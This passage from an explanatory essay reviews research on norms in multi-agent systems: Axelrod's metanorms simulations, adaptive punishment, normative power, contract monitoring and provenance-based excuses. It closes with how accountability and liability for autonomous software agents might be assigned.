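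After each round, high-scoring agents produce two copies of themselves, low-scoring agents disappear, and random mutations occasionally change an agent's boldness or vengefulness. The norm is established when boldness is low and vengefulness is high. Without metanorms, the norm was established in only one of Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations, and only partially. When Mahmoud and colleagues extended the runs to a million generations, the norm always collapsed.

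The norm collapses because punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and brings it no direct benefit. Once boldness is low, agents that don't punish do slightly better, and vengefulness declines. A mutation then produces a bold agent that nobody punishes, and its descendants take over. A single vengeful agent cannot reverse this, because it would have to do all the punishing and take the whole loss itself.

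Under metanorms, agents who fail to punish violators are themselves punished, and in short runs this established the norm. However, Galan and Izquierdo had found that nearly 70% of 1,000 runs ended in collapse when extended to a million generations. Mahmoud and colleagues traced much of this to the rule for copying agents. When nobody violates the norm, every score is zero, so every agent counts as a high scorer and is copied twice. Cutting the population back to 20 at random then causes large swings in vengefulness. After they corrected the rule, only 13% of 1,000 runs collapsed. The result also depended on the mutation rate. At a tenth of the original rate, 40% of runs collapsed, and at a hundredth, none did.

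This sensitivity is a reason not to read these percentages as forecasts for a real network. The simulation also lets agents punish someone for failing to act on a violation that the punishers did not see themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a version in which agents copied the strategy of a randomly chosen above-average performer. The norm was established in every long run of this version, but it collapsed in every long run when they required agents to have seen the original violation before punishing someone for ignoring it.

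They solved this by having agents learn from their own results. An agent that scores below average reduces its boldness by one-seventh if its violations have lowered its score overall, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. It also reduces its vengefulness if punishing has lowered its score more than failing to punish has, and otherwise raises it. With these small steps, one unusual agent could no longer shift the whole population, and the norm survived in all runs, even with the stricter rule about what agents had seen. The agents no longer need to know each other's strategies, but they still need to know the average score, which might be hard to supply in a decentralised network.

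### Fixed and adaptive punishment

Every punishment in those simulations reduces the recipient's payoff by the same amount, 9. In *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) argue that no fixed amount suits everyone. If a file-sharing network blocks a selfish user for 30 minutes when 10 would have changed its behaviour, the network loses 20 minutes of that user's contributions. Another user might need a block of more than 30 minutes to change its behaviour.

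In their adaptive scheme, each agent remembers its neighbours' recent behaviour and sets the punishment as follows:

punishment = share of remembered decisions that were violations × number of violations × basic unit

With a basic unit of 9, an agent with one violation in ten decisions would receive a punishment of 0.9, one with ten violations in 100 decisions would receive 9, and one with ten in ten would receive 90. Because the memory covers only a recent period, punishments fall when an agent improves. The same formula sets the punishment for failing to punish, based on an agent's record of letting violators off.

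They tested the scheme with 1,000 agents in a network where a few agents, the hubs, had many neighbours and most had few. Agents could see and punish only their neighbours. The gain from a violation, the harm to others and the punisher's loss were the same as in Axelrod's game. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time for a million steps.

| Punishment | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 9 | Boldness near 0, vengefulness between 0.4 and 0.7 |
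| Adaptive, basic unit 9 | Vengefulness between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Fixed at 1 | Norm not established |
| Adaptive, basic unit 1 | Norm established, but more slowly |

Fixed and adaptive punishment both discouraged violations at the higher amount, but adaptive punishment made agents more willing to enforce the norm. It also removed the need to find the right amount in advance, since an amount that was too low as a fixed punishment still worked as a starting point.

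Punishments could briefly become very high. With a basic unit of 9, they peaked at about 54 for bold agents with few neighbours, compared with 23 for bold hubs, which had more neighbours to punish them. Punishments for failing to punish reached 180, although most were below 9. With a unit of 1, the peaks for boldness and for failing to punish fell to 12 and 60, but a reluctant punisher had to be punished about 140 times, instead of 25, before it complied.

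In these experiments, agents never mistake compliance for a violation. If they did, the false entry in an agent's memory would also increase later punishments, so adaptive punishment could make wrongful sanctions worse. Neighbours also agree on how much to punish only because they have all seen the same violations. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues use reputation for cases where agents see less.

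### Who may impose a norm or a penalty

Any agent in these simulations may punish any neighbour. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a community with few violators could instead pay a small levy to a central enforcer. The community would then have to decide what the enforcer is allowed to do.

In the 2004 model, an agent adopts a norm only if the norm is addressed to it, the agent has not already adopted it, a recognised authority issued it, and the agent has a reason to stay in the society. López y López and colleagues do not require the norm to serve everyone's interests. A firm's rules may exist to make its owner a profit, but employees still adopt them as long as they want the job.

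*A Model of Normative Power* (Oren, Luck and Miles, 2010) covers authority, which the five-part norm leaves out. A normative power is the ability to create, change or remove norms, and agents hold these powers through their roles. Some powers can change other powers, so an organisation can delegate or withdraw authority while the system is running.

An agent can have a power without having permission to use it. Suppose an insurance broker's claims manager has the power to fine garages, but the broker forbids fines while a repair is in dispute. If the manager fines a garage during a dispute, the garage owes the money and the manager has violated a norm. If a junior clerk without the power sends the same demand, the garage owes nothing. A monitor that checks whether the garage has paid would therefore also have to check who sent the demand and what role the sender held at the time.

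## Whether explicit norms make autonomous systems accountable

A party is accountable to another when the other can require it to explain its conduct and bear consequences for it. Luck and his co-authors wrote mostly about responsibility, a closely related idea. In *Handling Mitigating Circumstances for Electronic Contracts*, Miles, Groth and Luck (2008) observe that contracts allocate responsibility for outcomes, let the parties know what to expect of each other and give them a basis for redress. Modgil and colleagues want monitors to explain violations so that managers can assign responsibility correctly and recognise good excuses. Luck drew on that monitoring work for part of his keynote at the 2015 International Conference on AI and Law.

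These papers do not argue outright that explicit norms make autonomous systems accountable, but they contain the materials for such an argument. Reconstructed from them, it has four premises:

- The parties agree in advance on what each of them must do.
- A monitor reliably detects any violation.
- Someone can trace the violation to its cause.
- Someone who is entitled to respond can do so effectively.

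If all four hold, a firm cannot escape blame by pointing out that its software made the decision.

### Agreement and detection

A firm that has signed a clause cannot later claim it did not know what the other side expected. But an agreement covers only what the drafters foresaw and binds only those who signed. If an aircraft stays on the ground because the engine manufacturer is late, the manufacturer answers to the airline. The passengers are not parties to that contract, so they cannot use it to demand an explanation from the manufacturer.

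Agreement is harder still when nobody designed the whole system. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe an agent that runs on a language model and uses add-on skills. Each skill passes its own safety review, but together they violate a regulation. Nobody had specified each party's obligations beforehand, so each can blame another. The example supports explicit norms as much as it counts against them, since a clause making one party answerable for the combined result would have settled who was responsible.

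Detecting violations depends on honest observers who can see enough of what the agents do. Accountability also requires that an accused party can challenge the finding. A recorded agreement on what counts as a violation leaves the accused fewer grounds for a challenge. This is fair only if the parties chose better evidence than the repair message in the aerospace prototype.

### Tracing a late repair down the supply chain

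The party that violated a norm may not have caused the problem. In *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues (2009) tried to trace violations of a simulated contract to their origin. The contract was between an engine manufacturer and a service site, which had seven days to repair an engine. The site could order parts from supplier 1 or supplier 2, but the contract prohibited supplier 3.

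A single transition network gives only the immediate reason for a violation, so Meneguzzi and colleagues chained explanations together. Their monitor passes every observation to every transition network, so one observation can change the status of several norms. For example, a request for a repair activates both the obligation to repair the engine and the permission to order from supplier 1. The monitor links the two norms through their shared observation, so a user who asks about the late repair also sees what happened to the order.

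In their first scenario, supplier 1 has the part in stock and promises to deliver it in time. The site orders it, but the engine is still not repaired by the eighth day. Monitoring only the contract's own norms produces an explanation with three facts: the site received a repair request, it ordered a part from supplier 1, and it did not repair the engine in time. A reader cannot tell from these whether the site chose its supplier badly or the supplier failed to deliver as promised.

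Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore added networks for steps that the contract did not regulate: the site's enquiry about the part, the supplier's reply, the site's decision on the bid, and delivery within the promised time. Each represents a permission, so nobody can violate it, and serves only to make the monitor collect more observations. The chain then extends from the repair to the supplier's promise and delivery. A user who wants more detail can add networks for the logistics firm that carried the part.

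Adding monitoring afterwards works well in a simulation, because the user can run it again. In a live contract, a monitoring network added after a late repair helps to explain only the next late repair, because nobody was observing the first delivery. The parties therefore have to guess in advance which events will matter.

Meneguzzi and colleagues also assume that the environment is fully observable. In practice, a parts supplier may have no contract with the manufacturer and no reason to let an observer into its warehouse. The chain can then be traced only as far as the order.

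Even when everything is observed, an observation shared by two norms shows that they are connected, but not that one event caused another. In this scenario, the repair request also activates the ban on supplier 3, which had nothing to do with the delay, so a person still has to judge which links mattered.

### A contract that makes its own deadline impossible

In the second scenario, the service site misses its deadline again, this time because supplier 1 cannot deliver in time, supplier 2 does not have the part, and the contract bans the use of supplier 3. The site can meet the deadline only by violating the ban. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest relaxing the ban when no other supplier can help. Under the revised contract, supplier 3 provides the part and the site delivers the engine.

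If the monitor had reported only the missed deadline, without the explanation, the site would have looked careless. The fault lay in the contract, which combined a deadline with a ban that could make the deadline impossible to meet.

However, the ban was not the only cause. Miles, Munroe and colleagues (2007), in *Modelling the Provenance of Data in Autonomous Systems*, use a common test, under which one event caused another only if the second would not have happened without the first, all else being equal. The ban passes this test, but so do supplier 1's slowness and supplier 2's lack of stock, because changing any one of the three would have prevented the delay. Meneguzzi and colleagues single out the ban because a designer can change it. That is a good reason to redraft the contract, but it does not settle who should pay for the late engine, since the site signed both clauses and may have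 charged for the risk.

Relaxing the ban could also move the violation to the manufacturer's contract with the airline. The simulation left out the airline, which restricts the parts that can be used. The manufacturer passes those restrictions on to the site. If it relaxes the ban for the site but its contract with the airline stays the same, the engine will come back on time with a forbidden part, and the manufacturer will be in violation.

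The same test can also find too few causes. Suppose a part arrives three days late, and the only mechanic is ill for the same three days. Either event alone would have delayed the repair, so removing one changes nothing, and neither passes the test. Theories of actual causality, which *Responsibility of AI Systems* surveys, are meant to identify who contributed to a particular outcome, including in cases like this. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a related problem, the responsibility gap, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but each member's share is unclear. Research on norms has moved towards these questions. The organisers of one Dagstuhl seminar on normative multi-agent systems wrote that earlier editions had concentrated on enforcement and that theirs would deal only with responsibility.

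### Four steps for judging an excuse

Miles, Groth and Luck consider what should happen once the cause is known. In their example, an airline may penalise an engine manufacturer if an aircraft stays on the ground too long because it has no working engine. The full penalty is 30% of the monthly payment. Because both firms want to keep working together, the airline may instead send a formal reprimand that acknowledges mitigating circumstances, or reconsider its restrictions on the manufacturer.

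The procedure relies on provenance, a record of the events that caused an outcome and how they are connected. It has four steps:

1. The monitor detects the violation and informs the manager, which Miles, Groth and Luck call the enforcer.
2. The manager looks up the recorded causes and uses rules to infer any that nobody recorded.
3. The manager compares the chain of causes with its policy on excuses.
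4. If the chain fits an excuse, the manager applies the response that the policy specifies.

One excuse is that the health data arrived late. The airline has to supply this data, which is recorded on the aircraft and which the manufacturer analyses to find possible faults. The airline believes the manufacturer needs it at least 10 hours in advance. If an engine is overdue for service less than 10 hours after the data arrived, the manager infers that the late data caused the delay. For example, if service was due at 15.00 and the data arrived at 08.00, the manufacturer had seven hours and gets a reprimand. It would lose 30% of its payment if the data had arrived at 04.00, eleven hours before the service was due.

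This rule assigns a cause based on timing alone. A manufacturer with no spare engines that day would have been late no matter when the data came, but the rule would still excuse it if the data came at 08.00.

The other excuse is a late part from a supplier that the airline required the manufacturer to use. The causal chain must run from the violation back through the part's arrival and the order to the clause that named the supplier. A manufacturer that chose a slow supplier itself gets no leniency.

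Miles, Groth and Luck explain that the excuse should apply if the part arrives less than 48 hours before the service is due, but their printed rule tests whether the manufacturer fitted the part within 48 hours of T1, a time the rule does not define. Elsewhere in the example, T1 is when the manufacturer ordered the part. If it means the same here, the rule would excuse the manufacturer if the supplier was quick and penalise it if the supplier was slow.

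The manufacturer could catch such an error only if it could read the policy. Miles, Groth and Luck let the airline choose whether to put the policy in the contract or keep it private. They point out that a party that knows the policy can work out what it can get away with. That is a real drawback, but secrecy weakens the agreement that the case for accountability depends on. A manufacturer that doesn't know which excuses count cannot tell whether the airline has judged it by the same policy as everyone else.

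Miles, Groth and Luck describe the work as preliminary and in need of practical tests.

### Who keeps the records, and who judges them

The four steps require more of agents than the monitoring framework does. Modgil and colleagues treat agents as black boxes, so that any firm's agent can join without revealing how it works. Miles, Groth and Luck need most agents to record what they did and what caused it, including the messages they received and the goals they were pursuing. An agent from an unknown firm could therefore take part in a monitored contract but have no records to support an excuse.

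A contract could oblige its parties to keep such records. A monitor could then check that an entry exists, but not whether the agent's stated reason was its real one. The inference rules can fill some gaps, but this adds more guesses like the one about health data.

The 2007 system by Miles, Munroe and colleagues requires whoever makes an entry to sign it digitally, so that others can hold the recorder to account. The signature stops a firm from disowning an entry, but the entry may still be false. In the health data example, the manufacturer records when the data arrived and would benefit from recording a later time. Because the system lets both the sender and the receiver record a message, the airline's entry could reveal a discrepancy, but it would take further evidence to establish which entry was false.

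The airline has a conflict of interest too. Miles, Groth and Luck note that the manager is often the party to the contract that gains when the other side fulfils the clause. To accept the excuse about health data, the airline has to admit its own lateness and give up 30% of a month's payment.

Their reason for leniency partly answers this difficulty, since an airline that rejects fair excuses may lose a good supplier. But that restrains the airline only if it needs the manufacturer's future business. A small garage that deals once with a large insurer has no such protection. The four steps allow the parties to name a neutral manager instead, but the parties would have to pay for it and give it access to records they might prefer to keep private.

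### Accountability as a relation between parties

Whether this amounts to accountability depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility and treats transparency as the way to achieve it. By that definition, chained explanations and provenance records supply much of what accountability requires.

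Singh, a computer scientist who also works on norms for agents, argues that norms help to ground accountability when they are relationships between agents, and that obligations involving only one agent, or none, are inadequate. On a relational view, tracing and punishment can exist without accountability. A speed camera linked to an automatic fine traces and punishes the driver, but nobody has to listen to the driver's explanation. Accountability can also exist without a sanction, as when an airline demands an explanation, finds it satisfactory and takes no further action.

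This is a good objection to the five-part norm, which specifies the target but not the party the target owes the duty to. The omission does little harm in a contract between two firms, because each firm knows who the other is and the procedure for excuses assigns a manager to each clause.

The difference between knowing what went wrong and having the right to demand an explanation matters more along a supply chain. An airline might trace a grounded aircraft to a late delivery by supplier 1, with which it has no contract. It can demand an explanation from the manufacturer, which can ask the service site, which can ask the supplier. Each firm can demand an explanation only from the next, even if that explanation covers the whole chain. If the service site goes out of business, the airline may know exactly what happened and still be unable to make the supplier answer for it.

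The four steps also lack a hearing where the manufacturer can give its side, so the manager decides from the records alone. The norm model could accommodate one with two more clauses. The first would oblige a party to explain a violation within, say, three days, and the second would oblige the manager to reply before imposing a penalty. A monitor could confirm that both messages were sent, but a person would have to judge whether the reply addressed the explanation.

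### Who bears a sanction placed on software

A program has no money of its own, so someone else has to pay any fine imposed on it. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro regards liability as a central issue in regulating increasingly autonomous systems. Commercial contracts avoid the worst of the problem because a firm is responsible for each agent. If the airline deducts 30%, the manufacturer loses the money and can then repair or replace the agent at fault.

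Deciding which firm is accountable is harder when several have contributed to the agent's behaviour. The 2007 system of Miles, Munroe and colleagues traces an outcome back through its recorded causes to the goal of an autonomous agent, and identifies that agent as ultimately responsible. In their hospital example, a "donor data collector", which may be a doctor or a program, starts an assessment of whether a dying patient can donate organs. Other agents test the patient's blood and ask the family for consent, and a decision maker uses the results. The system traces the decision back to the data collector, because the collector started the process and the other agents only reacted.

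Suppose the family refuses and the decision maker approves the donation anyway. The system classifies the outcome as undesirable for the data collector, because the data collector's goal was to respect the family's wishes. But the system still identifies the data collector as ultimately responsible, even though the decision maker made the mistake. Miles, Munroe and colleagues assume that the other agents had no choice, and they leave cooperation between autonomous agents to later work. Firms that sign a contract all have choices, so the method would need that extension before it could divide blame among them.

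Hu and colleagues try to divide responsibility among the people behind an agent. They assign each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it, and measure that party's contribution to a harm:

contribution = probability of the harm given what happened − probability of the harm without that party's decisions

Suppose a harm had a probability of 90%, which would have been 30% without a skill developer's decisions and 70% without those of the firm that deployed the agent. The developer contributed 60 percentage points and the firm 20, so if both could reasonably have foreseen the harm, the developer bears three times as much responsibility. A party that could not reasonably have foreseen it bears none. The standard is what a well-informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a developer cannot avoid responsibility by neglecting its own safety checks.

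Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or compensation schemes, but did not. The definitions fix the ratio between the developer's and the deployer's shares, but not how much is left over. They also have the same problem as the example of the late part and the sick mechanic. If either of two faulty skills would have caused the harm alone, removing one would not prevent it, so both developers have a contribution of zero and the institutions bear all the responsibility.

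Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe these probabilities directly, and propose approximating them from logs, replays and controlled removal of components. They report preliminary experiments in which they could estimate contributions while an agent was still running, early enough to intervene. This would improve on records that help only after harm has occurred. However, the experiments concern tracing and do not compare agents that only receive a rule with agents that face a sanction for violating it.

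That comparison would also have to specify how the sanction takes effect. Telling a language-model agent about a fine only adds text to its input, which may or may not change what it does next. The operator bears the loss and can retrain the agent, restrict its access or stop using it. If the operator is unknown or has no assets, the other party may be unable to recover anything, even with a complete record of the violation.
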